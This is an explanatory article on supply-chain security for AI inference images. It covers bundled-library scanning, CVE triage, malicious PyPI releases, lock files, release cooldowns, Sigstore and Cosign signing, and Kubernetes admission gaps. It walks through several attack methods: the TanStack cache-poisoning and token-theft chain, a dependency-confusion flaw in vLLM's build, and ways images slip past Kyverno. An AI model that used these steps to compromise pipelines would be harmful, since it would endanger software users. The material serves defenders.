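Python packages often include compiled libraries written in C or C++. OpenCV's package, for instance, usually comes with its own copy of FFmpeg, the media library involved in CVE-2026-22778. The operating system's package manager doesn't record these copies, so a scanner that relies on its records misses them.

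Alexopoulos and colleagues found copied libraries in only 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular Python packages, but so many other packages depend on these that the copies affect 28% of PyPI. They tested four existing tools on 217 copied libraries. The tools found 49% to 88% of the known flaws, but about 70% of their reports were wrong, often because the tools ignored backported fixes. The researchers' own tool compares the unchanged part of each library with a database of files from Linux distributions. It made almost no mistakes, but the test favoured it because the same comparison also supplied the correct answer for 188 of the 217 libraries.

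Some packages now carry an SBOM of their copied libraries. The packaging tool that generates these SBOMs omits libraries that developers compiled themselves, so the list can look complete when it isn't. Java has the same problem. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) reports 648 vulnerable library files inside plugins for Jenkins, a program many companies use to build software. In 55% of these cases, the plugin's declared dependencies either omitted the library or listed a safe version of it.

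Scanners probably also miss some vulnerabilities in GPU libraries, although these studies didn't measure this. NVIDIA distributes parts of its CUDA software as Python packages with names such as `nvidia-cublas-cu12`. A scanner may list such a package correctly but fail to match it to an advisory filed under "CUDA Toolkit".

Source code that programmers copy by hand leaves no package record, which is how SGLang ended up with the same pickle flaw as vLLM but not the same CVE number. A flaw that nobody has reported, like the one at NEAR AI, isn't in any vulnerability database.

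Dependency scanning does not cover the contents of model files, which operators usually store outside the image. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) mentions CVE-2025-32434, a critical flaw that let a model file run code when PyTorch loaded it. A dependency scanner would report the old version of PyTorch, but it would not open the model file that contained the attack.

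### Sorting the findings for an inference image

The little published data on AI images suggests that many findings concern ordinary software. Red Hat's *rhsa 2026:3462* (2026), an advisory for its vLLM image, includes flaws in SQLite, a small database, and libtiff, which reads TIFF pictures. Chainguard's *tritonserver-vllm-backend* lists open medium-severity flaws in vLLM, Python and Perl, even though Chainguard sells images meant to have as few known flaws as possible. vLLM itself also accounts for a fair number of findings. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) counted 31 CVEs for vLLM and 18 for PyTorch, which has about 16 times as much code.

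Operators can't investigate several hundred findings each week, so they can start with those on lists of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, such as CISA's catalogue. These lists omit some exploited flaws. GCVE's *CVE-2023-48022* describes a flaw with a severity score of 9.8 in Ray, a distributed-computing system. Decoy servers were still recording attempts to exploit it on 27 October 2026, more than two years after the first, but according to the same record it was not in CISA's catalogue.

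For flaws not on any list, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers anywhere will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Most scores are very low. GCVE's *CVE-2025-66448* (2025) lists a score of 0.66% for a remote code execution flaw in vLLM, which was higher than the scores of about half of all CVEs. GCVE's *CVE-2025-62426* (2025) lists 0.09% for a flaw that could only overload vLLM.

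Suppose a company scans its inference image with two scanners. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Both reports together | 640 |
| After counting each flaw once | 430 |
| After removing flaws that the distribution has already fixed | 300 |
| Of these 300: known to be exploited | 3 |
| Not on a list, but EPSS of at least 1% | 17 |
| EPSS below 1%, but in the engine itself | 8 |
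| Total for a person to examine | 28 |
| Of these 28: vulnerable code runs in this deployment | 10 |
| Of these 10: outsiders can reach it through the public API | 4 |

The company should fix the last four at once. It might allow a week for the six that an attacker could reach only from inside the network, since an intruder there could use them to go further. The other 290 can wait for the next routine rebuild of the image. For the 18 that somebody examined and set aside, the company can record the reason in a VEX statement.

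The inference engine has its own row because of flaws like CVE-2025-66448, which allows remote code execution. With a 1% EPSS threshold and no exception for the engine, the company would have given this flaw the lowest priority. EPSS scores describe the internet in general and don't account for which programs a company exposes to its customers.

Many low scores can also add up to a substantial risk. If each of the 272 findings that nobody examined has a 0.2% chance of exploitation this month, and the chances are independent, the chance that attackers exploit at least one of them somewhere is 1 − 0.998²⁷², or 42%. So the company should repeat the matching every day, which takes little work with the saved SBOM.

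### Malware that nobody has reported yet

Most of the flaws that dependency scanning finds are honest mistakes by programmers. An attacker who gains control of a genuine package can also publish a release containing malware, and scanners have no advisory to match until somebody notices.

Malicious releases of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI in March 2026, after attackers had compromised the Trivy scanner. According to PyPI's *Incident Report*, the malware ran as soon as somebody installed the package, and it stole passwords and keys. PyPI received the first report after 1 hour and 19 minutes and blocked the releases 2 hours and 32 minutes after their upload. By then, people and automated systems had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. A scan the next day would have identified the bad version, but only after the malware had stolen the keys.

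PyPI (2025) dealt with 66% of that year's malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day. Those times don't include how long a package was available before somebody reported it. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024.

Other tools look for suspicious behaviour instead of known names. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector that examined 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. Each day it found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised only two false alarms. But according to Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns*, the company's own detector, GuardDog, catches malware only if it has a rule for the attacker's method. The check also has to come before installation, because 94% of the malicious packages in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) attacked during installation.

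### Pinning and lock files

A project pins a package by asking for one exact version instead of the newest. PyPI compared downloads during the LiteLLM attack with the usual rate and estimated that 40 to 50% of installations were unpinned. Anyone who had pinned an earlier version did not get the malware.

Pinning LiteLLM alone doesn't fix the versions of its dependencies or guarantee the contents of the downloaded file. A lock file with hashes does both. It records the version and download hash of every package, and the installer rejects any file whose hash differs. PyPI recommends such lock files for all applications and warns that the output of `pip freeze` is not a proper lock file because it contains no hashes. Python's standard installer has an experimental command, `pip lock`, that generates a lock file with hashes. Willison tried it on two packages and got a 519-line file, so people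 are unlikely to maintain lock files by hand.

vLLM's own build shows why the hashes matter. According to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-54232*, the instructions for building vLLM's image fetched a package called flashinfer-jit-cache from a separate server but also allowed the installer to look on PyPI, where nobody had registered that name. An attacker could have registered it, uploaded a package with the expected version number and run code as root during the build. Every image from that build could then have contained a back door. A pinned version would not have helped, but a pinned hash would have. vLLM's developers fixed the mistake in version 0.22.1.

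If a developer creates or updates a lock file during an attack, the file records the hash of the malware. A locked package also keeps its flaws until somebody changes the lock. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) simulated past installations from npm, the main JavaScript registry, and found that pinning only a project's direct dependencies left it with more outdated and vulnerable packages. In large projects, it even increased exposure to malicious updates. The paper attributes that second result to how npm chooses versions, so it may not hold for Python, and it concerns pins on direct dependencies rather than complete lock files.

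### Waiting before installing new releases

The community catches most malicious releases quickly, so a project can avoid many of them with a cooldown, which means refusing any release less than a few days old. PyPI's guidance suggests three days, which a developer can set once for a whole machine with the option `exclude-newer = "P3D"` in the installer uv, or `uploaded-prior-to` in pip.

The evidence for cooldowns is fairly good, but it covers only attacks that people noticed. Nesbitt's *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (2026) cites a review by William Woodruff of ten attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes several very popular npm packages whose poisoned versions were online for about two hours in September 2025. GitHub admits that a cooldown does little against a back door that stays dormant for months.

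GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced in July that Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates, would by default wait three days after a release before proposing it. Before that, few projects had chosen to wait. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found 135 adopters among 1,462 popular projects that used the tool. Most chose seven days, perhaps less from calculation than because of settings checkers. A checker's warning prompted many of the adopters to add a cooldown, and one such checker, zizmor, flags anything shorter than seven days.

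A developer can easily bypass a cooldown by accident, for example by setting it for one project and then running `pip install` in another folder. A cooldown also fails if the company downloads from a mirror that keeps releases after PyPI has removed them, because a malicious package is still there after the three-day wait. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports more than 4,500 malicious packages on PyPI's major mirrors.

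Cooldowns also face a moral objection. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait depend on others to get hacked first, and that the method would stop working if everybody used it. The second claim seems too strong, since researchers and automated detectors examine new releases without installing them in real systems. PyPI automatically blocked a poisoned release of another package, telnyx, after trusted reporters flagged it. But 13 users reported the LiteLLM malware, and some of them may have found it only after it compromised their systems. The essay proposes instead that the registry hold every new release for a few days, as Debian does before moving a package into its testing version. That would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns, but somebody would have to decide which urgent fixes could skip the wait.

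### Comparing the two risks

Waiting to update also delays fixes. A few days hardly matter while a flaw is unknown. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) puts the median time from first vulnerable release to fix at 59 months. But once the fix is public, attackers can study it, and each further day of waiting is much more dangerous.

If a company waits d days before every update, its expected number of break-ins per year from these two causes is roughly

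R(d) = M × S(d) + V × (1 − e^(−hd))

M is the number of malicious releases that would be installed per year with no waiting period, and S(d) is the share of those still undetected after d days. V is the number of urgent security fixes per year, and h is the daily risk of a break-in through each flaw while its fix is waiting.

The table gives the results for 100 companies over a year. The assumed values are 0.2 for M, 6 for V and 1% for h, and S falls from 100% to 35%, 25%, 20% and 15% at the delays shown. These values are invented, except that 20% at seven days matches Woodruff's eight attacks in ten. In the last column, urgent fixes go in at once and only routine updates wait. Urgent fixes are assumed to account for 2% of the malware risk.

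| Delay in days | Break-ins from malware | Break-ins from unfixed flaws | Total with one rule | Total with separate rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 13 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 18 | 23 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 41 | 45 | 4 |
| 14 | 3 | 78 | 81 | 3 |

If one rule covers every update, the best of these delays is one day, and two weeks is by far the worst, though it looks cautious. If the daily risk h is only 0.1%, the best single delay is three days, with a total of about 7. Separate rules still do better, because most of the malware risk comes from routine updates, while most of the risk from delay comes from a few urgent fixes.

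PyPI and GitHub both recommend this separation. Dependabot proposes a security update as soon as it has an advisory, whatever the cooldown, but GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* points out that somebody has to switch security updates on. A project that slows its routine updates without switching them on has mistakenly applied one rule to both kinds of update. According to Nesbitt, Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, automatically lifts the cooldown for any package whose installed version has an advisory.

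An urgent update that bypasses the cooldown should still be pinned to one exact version, as in PyPI's own example. A rule to install the newest release immediately would let attackers bypass the cooldown too, since someone with a stolen account can publish a malicious release the day after a genuine fix.

The separation works less well when the fix comes out before the advisory. LiteLLM's fix for the login bypass was available at least two days before the advisory reached GitHub's database. A tool that relies on advisories would have treated the release as routine until then, so skipping a three-day cooldown would have saved a day at most. Somebody should read the release notes for the gateway and the engine on the day they appear, because strangers can attack both directly. For the hundreds of libraries underneath, it is usually fine to wait until an advisory reaches the database.

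## How does signing a container image work, and what does verification prove?

A company that decides to install an update still has to make sure that the image it downloads is the one the developers published. A signature can show that if the company checks it against the right name and then runs exactly the image it checked.

### From manifest to signature

Every container image has a manifest, a short text file that lists the digests of the image's layers and settings. The image's digest is the hash of that file. If somebody changes one byte in a layer, the layer's digest changes, so the manifest and the image's digest have to change too. A signature on the image's digest therefore covers every file in the image.

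An image built for several kinds of processor also has an index that lists the manifest for each one. A signature on the index covers those manifests indirectly, but a verifier who starts from the digest of a single manifest won't find a signature attached only to the index. According to NVIDIA's *Supply Chain Verification*, the open-source signing program Cosign has an option to sign the index and every manifest below it.

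With an ordinary key pair, Cosign signs the image's digest and stores the signature next to the image in the registry. To verify the image, a user's copy of Cosign looks up the digest and checks the signature with the public key. Someone who breaks into the registry can replace the image, but can't produce a valid signature for the replacement without the private key.

That makes the private key worth stealing. Anyone who copies it can sign whatever they like on their own machine, and the developers may never find out.

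### Signing without a stored key

Sigstore is a set of free programs and services, including Cosign, with which developers can sign without keeping a key. Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability*, divide such a system into a signing program, a service that confirms the signer's identity, an authority that issues certificates, and public logs. When LiteLLM publishes a release, these parts work together as follows:

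1. GitHub runs LiteLLM's release workflow and gives it a token. The token names the repository, workflow file and branch, and GitHub has signed it.
2. Cosign creates a key pair for this release only.
3. Cosign sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that links the public key to the workflow's identity.
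4. Cosign signs the image's digest with the private key and then discards the key.
5. Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, records the signature and returns a proof that it has done so.

Someone who breaks into LiteLLM's systems the day after an image is signed finds no signing key to steal. But users depend on GitHub to issue accurate tokens, on Fulcio to check them, and on LiteLLM to keep intruders out of the signing workflow.

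Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one root hash is left. To prove that an entry is in the log, Rekor supplies the neighbouring hash at each level. The verifier combines these with the entry's own hash and compares the result with the root, which Rekor has signed. A log of a billion entries needs only about 30 hashes per proof, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. If Rekor altered an old entry, the root would change, and auditors who had kept an earlier root would notice. The proof comes with the signature, so users can check it without contacting Rekor.

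Developers can also search the log for signatures made in their name. If LiteLLM's developers found an entry that matched none of their releases, they would know that somebody had misused the project's identity. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a signing system built around Fulcio and Rekor, in which entries typically took about 12 minutes to appear in the log.

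### What the verifier checks

Fotiou and colleagues accept an image only if it passes every one of a set of checks. Splitting their combined check of the certificate and identity in two, and counting the comparison of digests separately, gives six:

| Check | Attack it stops |
|---|---|
| The downloaded image has the digest in the signature | Changing the image on its way, or attaching a genuine signature to a different image |
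| The signature matches the public key in the certificate | Making up a signature |
| A trusted authority issued the certificate | Writing oneself a certificate in LiteLLM's name |
| The certificate's identity and issuer are on the operator's list | Signing malware with a genuine certificate in the attacker's own name |
| The log contains the signature | Signing in secret, where the developers can't notice |
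| The log recorded the signature while the certificate was valid | Using a one-time key that somebody obtained after the certificate had expired |

Fotiou and colleagues write that the last check also prevents attackers from reusing stale signatures. That seems too strong, because the check compares dates that don't change after signing. An old release with known flaws that passed when it came out will always pass. To block old releases, an operator needs a separate rule about versions.

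An attacker who takes over an identity on the operator's list can publish a malicious image that passes all six checks until somebody spots its entry in the log. Developers who inspect the log at regular intervals see the entry within one interval, and after half an interval on average, which is 30 minutes for hourly inspections. Fotiou and colleagues suggest that operators could refuse any image whose log entry is younger than a chosen age. This is a cooldown for images, and it delays urgent fixes in the same way. Monitoring works only if the entry looks wrong, and an attacker who gets the real workflow to publish an ordinary-looking release may leave an entry that nobody questions.

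### Verifying a LiteLLM release

LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* contains a complete example. The operator gives Cosign three values:

| Value | LiteLLM's example |
|---|---|
| Image | `ghcr.io/berriai/litellm:v1.108.15` |
| Identity | `BerriAI/project-releaser/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main` |
| Issuer | `token.actions.githubusercontent.com` |

The actual command gives the identity and issuer as full web addresses. BerriAI is the company behind LiteLLM, and `project-releaser` is a repository it uses for releases. LiteLLM separated releasing from testing to make the release credentials harder for an attacker to reach. The rest of the identity gives the workflow file and the branch, `main`. The issuer shows that GitHub issued the token that identifies the workflow, so verification fails if the token came from another login service.

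If verification succeeds, Cosign reports that it validated the signature's claims, found proof of the log entry and verified the certificate. This list doesn't include the identity, so a command that accepted almost any identity would produce the same output.

LiteLLM uses the same identity for every keyless release. A valid signature therefore shows that LiteLLM's release workflow signed the image, but not that the image is version 1.108.15. Someone who could move the tag could point it at an older keyless release, and the check would still pass.

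NVIDIA avoids this problem with AICR, its software for setting up GPU clusters, by including the release tag in the identity. An operator who checks for the exact identity of v1.1.2 will reject an image that the workflow signed for v1.1.1. But the expected identity then changes with each release. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) found that rules that raise an alert whenever a package's full signing identity changes did so for 75.8% of the packages with at least two keyless releases, largely because the certificates named the branch or tag. A tool that fills in the expected tag avoids these alerts, which people would soon stop reading if they came with every release.

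Operators can forget to run Cosign by hand, so LiteLLM also explains how to make Kubernetes check images automatically. The operator installs the Sigstore Policy Controller, an admission controller (a program that can refuse a container before Kubernetes starts it). The operator then writes a policy containing the image name pattern `ghcr.io/berriai/litellm*` and the identity and issuer from the table, and labels each namespace, or section of the cluster, where the policy should apply. The controller then rejects any matching image in those namespaces that lacks a signature from LiteLLM's workflow.

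LiteLLM's images are also available under a second address, `docker.litellm.ai`, which this pattern doesn't match. An operator who uses both addresses has to list both.

### Three mistakes that defeat the check

Anyone with a GitHub account can write a workflow that gets a genuine certificate from Fulcio and signs malware with it. A policy that accepts any valid signer would accept that malware. Cosign also accepts a pattern in place of an exact identity, but a pattern that covers everything in BerriAI's account would accept a signature from a forgotten test workflow. LiteLLM therefore tells operators to give the exact identity.

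Even an exact identity can be too broad. The workflow that signs AICR's images is reusable, so any other repository can call it, and the certificate's identity names the workflow regardless of who calls it. A stranger could therefore use NVIDIA's workflow to sign something of their own. The certificate records the calling repository in a separate field, so NVIDIA tells operators to also require `NVIDIA/aicr` there. Kyverno, another admission controller, can check this field with its newer type of policy, but the Sigstore Policy Controller can't. When NVIDIA tested a Sigstore policy that required a different repository, it still accepted AICR's image.

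Another mistake is to verify a tag and then deploy the tag. If a release pipeline checks `v1.108.15` at 10:00, Kubernetes downloads it at 10:05, and somebody moves the tag in between, Kubernetes runs an image that nobody checked. Operators can avoid this by looking up the digest first, verifying it, and putting it in the deployment settings. Kyverno can do this automatically by replacing each tag with the digest it has just verified. LiteLLM promises never to overwrite its numbered release tags, but verification is meant to avoid relying on such a promise. LiteLLM's example pipeline check uses a tag, so operators who copy it need to add the digest themselves.

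The third mistake is to leave an old key in the policy. The Sigstore Policy Controller accepts an image if any one of the listed authorities matches. This lets both old and new releases run while a company moves from one key to another. But if the policy lists both the new workflow identity and an old key, a thief with the old key can sign malware, and the controller will accept it without a signature from the new workflow.

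### Rotated keys and old releases

The list of authorities can grow quickly. LiteLLM, for example, replaced its first key after an attack on its release pipeline in October 2026, and stopped using stored keys three weeks later.

| LiteLLM images | What to check them against |
|---|---|
| Before version 1.83.0 | Nothing, because LiteLLM did not sign them |
| From 1.83.0 until the release of 1.107.0 on 21 October 2026 | First key |
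| Published from 24 October to 15 November 2026 | Second key |
| Published since 1.111.0-dev.3 on 15 November 2026 | Workflow identity |

An operator can't tell which row applies from the version number alone. Version 1.108.9 is signed with the second key, while 1.108.10, a later patch, has a keyless signature even though its number is lower than 1.111.0.

After a key is replaced, its old signatures remain mathematically valid, and any new signature a thief makes with it will be valid too. LiteLLM tells operators to trust the first key only on images published before 1.107.0, but a policy that just lists the key doesn't enforce that cutoff. An operator who still needs one of those releases would do better to allow its exact digest, taken from a record made before the attack, and leave the key out of the policy.

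Operators also need to get the right public key. LiteLLM's address for each key includes the hash of the commit that introduced it, so nobody can substitute another key at the same address. LiteLLM has also published a fingerprint for the second key, which operators can compare with the key they download.

Keyless signing has no public key to replace. But if LiteLLM moved its releases to a new workflow, operators would have to add the new identity and remove the old one. Forgetting to remove the old identity would cause the same problem as keeping an old key.

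### Enforcement and its gaps

Whether an operator can enforce LiteLLM's signatures depends on the platform:

| Platform | Built-in check of LiteLLM's keyless signatures | What LiteLLM suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes, including Google's and Amazon's versions | None | Add the Sigstore Policy Controller |
| Google Cloud Run | None; Google's Binary Authorization checks only against public keys | Run Cosign in the pipeline and deploy by digest |
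| Amazon ECS | None | Run Cosign in the pipeline before updating the service |

LiteLLM improved its own security by switching to keyless signing, but the change left some Google customers without a ready-made way to verify its images, because Google's tool can only check signatures made with a stored key.

NVIDIA distinguishes advisory checks from binding ones. A check in a pipeline is advisory, because anybody with the cluster's credentials can skip it by installing an image directly, while an admission controller's check is binding, because the cluster itself blocks images that fail it. On Cloud Run and ECS, the operator can at least give the credentials only to the pipeline.

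Binding checks have gaps too. NVIDIA tested policies for Kyverno version 1.19.2 and published the cases in which images got through:

| Gap | What NVIDIA observed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A different spelling of the address | Kyverno rejected an old AICR release at `ghcr.io` but admitted it at `ghcr.io:443` | Add a policy that covers every image |
| Image volumes, which supply files to a container from a second image | Kyverno admitted an unsigned volume alongside signed containers | Forbid image volumes |
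| Exempt namespaces | Kyverno admitted an unchecked image in `kube-public` | Change the default exemptions |
| Kyverno switched off and on again | Kubernetes admitted an unsigned image in a gap of about 16 seconds | Run at least two copies of Kyverno |

During that 16-second gap, the policy's status still showed it as active. NVIDIA therefore recommends monitoring the connection between Kubernetes and Kyverno instead. The gap with image volumes matters for AI deployments because operators might well use these volumes to supply model files.

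Strict enforcement can also stop a service from recovering. When NVIDIA made the registry unreachable, Kyverno refused every matching image, including one it had verified minutes earlier. Existing containers kept running, but Kubernetes couldn't replace any that failed. An operator who enforces signatures therefore needs a registry about as reliable as the cluster's control plane.

Many images on a cluster are not signed by their developers, or are signed with dozens of keys. A company can copy all its images to a private registry, sign the copies with its own key and admit only those copies to the cluster. The signature then shows that the company's pipeline approved the image, so it is only as informative as the checks in that pipeline. For AICR's images, NVIDIA shows how to require both the company's signature and NVIDIA's.

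If verification is optional, an attacker can avoid it by leaving the signature out. WhatsApp's Private Processing had this flaw in 2025, when phones checked a signed statement only if the server sent one. AICR's command for verifying bundles of deployment settings has a similar weakness. By default, it requires only the highest level of trust that the bundle can reach, so an unsigned bundle passes. NVIDIA tells operators to set the required level explicitly.

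### Model weights need their own signature

NVIDIA packages many models as NIM containers, which include an inference engine and settings. As with vLLM's image, the weights usually come separately. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* uses a container for Llama 3.1 70B as its example. A file in the image lists several profiles, each for different hardware, and gives the name and version of the model files that the container should download from NVIDIA's catalogue. The image's signature covers this list but not the downloaded files.

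NVIDIA signs model files with OpenSSF Model Signing, a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation. A model can consist of dozens of files, including weights, settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the signing tool hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the whole list. This prevents an attacker from combining genuine weights with a genuine tokenizer from a different version, which separate signatures on each file would allow. The signature is in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. A publisher can sign with a stored key, a company certificate or Sigstore's keyless method.

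To verify a NIM model, the operator has to:

1. find the profile that the container uses, and look up the model's name and version in the image;
2. download the model and its signature from the catalogue;
3. download NVIDIA's public certificate;
4. run the verification tool, which reports an error if any file doesn't match.

NIM doesn't check signatures automatically. It does compare the files it downloads with expected checksums, which catches damaged downloads, but NVIDIA describes the signature check as separate. The manual procedure also has a gap, because the operator verifies a copy in their own folder while the container normally downloads another. Unless the operator makes the container use the verified folder or compares the two copies, the check applies to files that the container never loads.

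The certificate comes from the same NVIDIA catalogue server as the model. An attacker who controlled that server could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. An operator can reduce this risk by saving the certificate once and using that copy to verify later downloads.

A model signature would help against an attacker who altered a model repository to exploit CVE-2026-22807, the flaw that made vLLM run code from the repository without permission. The altered file would no longer match the manifest. The signature would not help if the publisher had included harmful code, and it doesn't show how the model behaves.

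### What NVIDIA signs

NVIDIA's documents describe different kinds of evidence for different products. A key signature shows only that NVIDIA approved an image, while build provenance also records how NVIDIA built it.

| NVIDIA product | Signature | Build provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Container images in the NGC catalogue | Yes, with NVIDIA's key | The catalogue's security documentation mentions none |
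| Seven AICR images | No separate signature; keyless signatures on the provenance and other records | Yes |
| AICR Operator preview images | The same kind of provenance signature, from a different workflow | Yes |
| Models in the NGC catalogue | Yes, with OpenSSF Model Signing | The model-signing documentation mentions none |

Someone who checks an AICR image's provenance can find the exact source commit and the GitHub run that built the image, and read the public build log. NVIDIA puts this provenance at Level 3 of SLSA, a scale for how well a build system resists tampering. A customer who checks an ordinary catalogue image learns that the holder of NVIDIA's key signed it, but not which source code or build produced it. NVIDIA may keep such records internally.

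NVIDIA's documents are inconsistent about whether every model in its catalogue is signed. According to its article on model signing, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes there since March 2025, but elsewhere it describes complete coverage as an eventual goal. The difference may come from older models or from models by other publishers. Operators can check whether a particular model is signed by looking for a "Signed" badge on its catalogue page.

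AICR's images also carry an SBOM and a VEX document for each type of processor. These are harder to enforce than the provenance. When Kyverno looks up a tag, it gets the digest of the index, but the SBOM is attached to one platform's manifest, so a policy that required the SBOM rejected the genuine image in NVIDIA's tests. Very large SBOMs also cause problems because Kyverno limits the data it loads for a policy to 2 MiB by default. A test with an SBOM padded to 5.5 MB failed until NVIDIA raised the limit.

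Most of the released images have an empty VEX document. According to NVIDIA, this means the company has not dismissed any scanner findings for that image. The image may still have vulnerabilities.

### Whether people verify

Developers sign software much more often than they check signatures. *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024, presented at a USENIX conference in 2025) reports interviews with 18 practitioners. All 18 said that their teams signed final products. Only two, both from the same organisation, described verifying the build's signature before deployment, and only three described verifying signatures on other people's software. One participant said that if a colleague stopped signing code changes, "I don't think much would really happen."

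The interviewers recruited mainly experts, some through a foundation that supports cloud software, so ordinary companies probably verify even less. Many participants relied on code review, scanning or their own copies of dependencies instead. Code review and scanning can find flaws that a signature can't reveal, but none of these methods shows who published an image.

Participants had the most trouble with keys, both in protecting private keys and in distributing public ones. Keyless signing removes much of that work, but Kalu and colleagues found that it brings other difficulties. They collected about 3,900 public problem reports from five signing systems, including Sigstore, and judged 2,965 of them to concern usability. Of the places where problems appeared, 19% were in the command-line tools and 15% in policies and configuration. One report was about Cosign documentation that left the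 identity and issuer out of a verification command. In another system, Notation, an error message hid a mismatch between the signer's identity and the policy. A user who sees only "verification failed" may be tempted to loosen the policy until the error goes away.

The study has two limitations as evidence about signing. Nearly half of the 2,965 reports came from HashiCorp Vault, and many of those may have little to do with signatures because Vault stores passwords and other secrets. In addition, a language model classified most of the reports. Its labels matched people's almost perfectly on which reports concerned usability, but matched their detailed themes in only 62.5% of the test cases.

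Usability reports about Cosign fell by 3.75% a month, or roughly 84% over four years. The tool has probably become easier to use, though people may also have stopped reporting problems they had learned to work around. Reports about OpenPubKey, a newer system, rose by about 4% a month.

AI agents now write some release pipelines, but they seldom add verification. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) examined 9,659 changes that agents made to files for releasing or testing software. Only 23 mentioned a program that verifies signatures. None of the 23 removed a check or made it optional, and seven added one. Many of the other files may not have needed verification, so its absence isn't necessarily a mistake. But an operator who asks an agent to set up deployments should probably ask for verification explicitly.

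### Whether a secure registry is enough

Some engineers doubt that signatures are worth this effort. They point out that registries now require stronger logins, record who publishes what and encrypt downloads. They argue that if the registry is secure, a user can simply download the image and compare its checksum.

Kalu and Davis (2025) concede in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* that a signature can be redundant when a user downloads directly from a well-protected registry, since the registry has already confirmed the publisher's identity and the file's integrity. They argue that signing still matters because software often takes a less direct route. A company may download through a caching proxy, copy images to a private registry or carry them on a disk to a network without internet access. A signature can accompany the image to those places, where the original registry's protections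 no longer apply.

Registries can also be compromised. Attackers broke into RubyGems, the package registry for the Ruby language, in 2013, and a bug discovered in 2016 could have let someone replace certain packages there. Users with independent signatures could have checked their packages without relying on RubyGems' own records.

The argument about copies applies strongly to AI deployments, where images are large and companies often keep them close to their GPU machines. It is weaker for an operator who already pins images by digest, because a digest copied from a trustworthy source protects an image through any number of proxies and disks without a signature. Kalu and Davis count digests that a publisher distributes through its own secure channel as a form of signing, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. A signature is most useful when a new release comes out, because the operator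 doesn't yet have a digest to compare and has to decide whether the new image came from the same developers.

A signature also gives little information about which registry an image came from. McCann (2026), in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, notes that if a publisher uploads the same signed file to two registries, the signatures are identical. McCann proposes that each registry add its own signature, which would help a company that wants to accept certain packages only from its private registry. In NVIDIA's tests, Kyverno admitted a company-signed image from a second registry because the policy checked the signature and not the source. This is harmless for most operators, since the contents are the same. But a company that uses its private registry to withdraw vulnerable versions would need a separate rule about the source to keep out old signed copies from elsewhere.

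## How did validly signed releases come to carry malware in 2026?

A signature can reveal that somebody replaced an image after its developers signed it. In May and October 2026, attackers intervened before signing by taking over parts of the release pipelines of two open-source projects, TanStack and LiteLLM. They published malware under the projects' own identities, so a user who checked the signatures would have found them valid.

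### What build provenance records

An image signature links a digest to a key or an identity. Build provenance also names the source repository, the workflow and the kind of machine that built the file. For example, a TanStack package's provenance may state that a GitHub-hosted machine built it from the repository `TanStack/router`, using the workflow `release.yml` on the `main` branch. Engineers call this kind of signed statement an attestation, a term chip makers also use for their hardware reports.

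SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades build systems by how hard it is to make them produce false or misleading provenance.

| Build level | What the build system has to do | What an attacker may still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produce provenance | Write false provenance |
| 2 | Build on a hosted platform that authenticates the provenance | Interfere with a build from inside, or from another build |
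| 3 | Isolate builds from one another and from the signing secrets | Supply malicious source code, or break into the platform itself |

Level 2 provenance is already useful against impostors. For example, anyone who had registered the unclaimed PyPI name in vLLM's build instructions could not have produced Level 2 provenance naming the real project's repository, so an installer that required that provenance would have rejected the upload.

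A project's builds often share a cache of downloaded packages, which saves time but lets one build affect the next. SLSA Level 3 requires that no build can put false entries in another's cache, influence a later build's environment, or reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance. The platform must also generate or check every provenance field itself.

At Level 2, a user has to trust every developer who can influence the pipeline, while at Level 3 the user mainly has to trust the platform. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared, reusable workflow instead of writing their own. Whoever controls the shared workflow can influence every build that uses it.

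### The attack on TanStack

TanStack publishes JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm. According to SLSA, the attack went as follows:

1. The attacker copied the repository and opened a pull request, which is a proposal to change the code. One of TanStack's workflows used a GitHub trigger called `pull_request_target`, so it ran the attacker's code with the privileges of TanStack's own repository.
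2. That code altered the packages in a cache, under the name that the release workflow would look up later.
3. The release workflow loaded the altered cache. It also had permission to request an identity token from GitHub.
4. The attacker's code, now running inside the release workflow, searched the machine's memory, found the token and published straight to npm.

The attacker's code bypassed the release workflow's rules about when to publish by using the token directly. The attacker also used the token to get a genuine certificate from Sigstore and sign the provenance. The resulting attestations named the right repository, workflow and branch, and were indistinguishable from those on a normal release. TanStack had no long-lived signing key to steal, but the attacker needed only a short-lived token and the ability to use it immediately.

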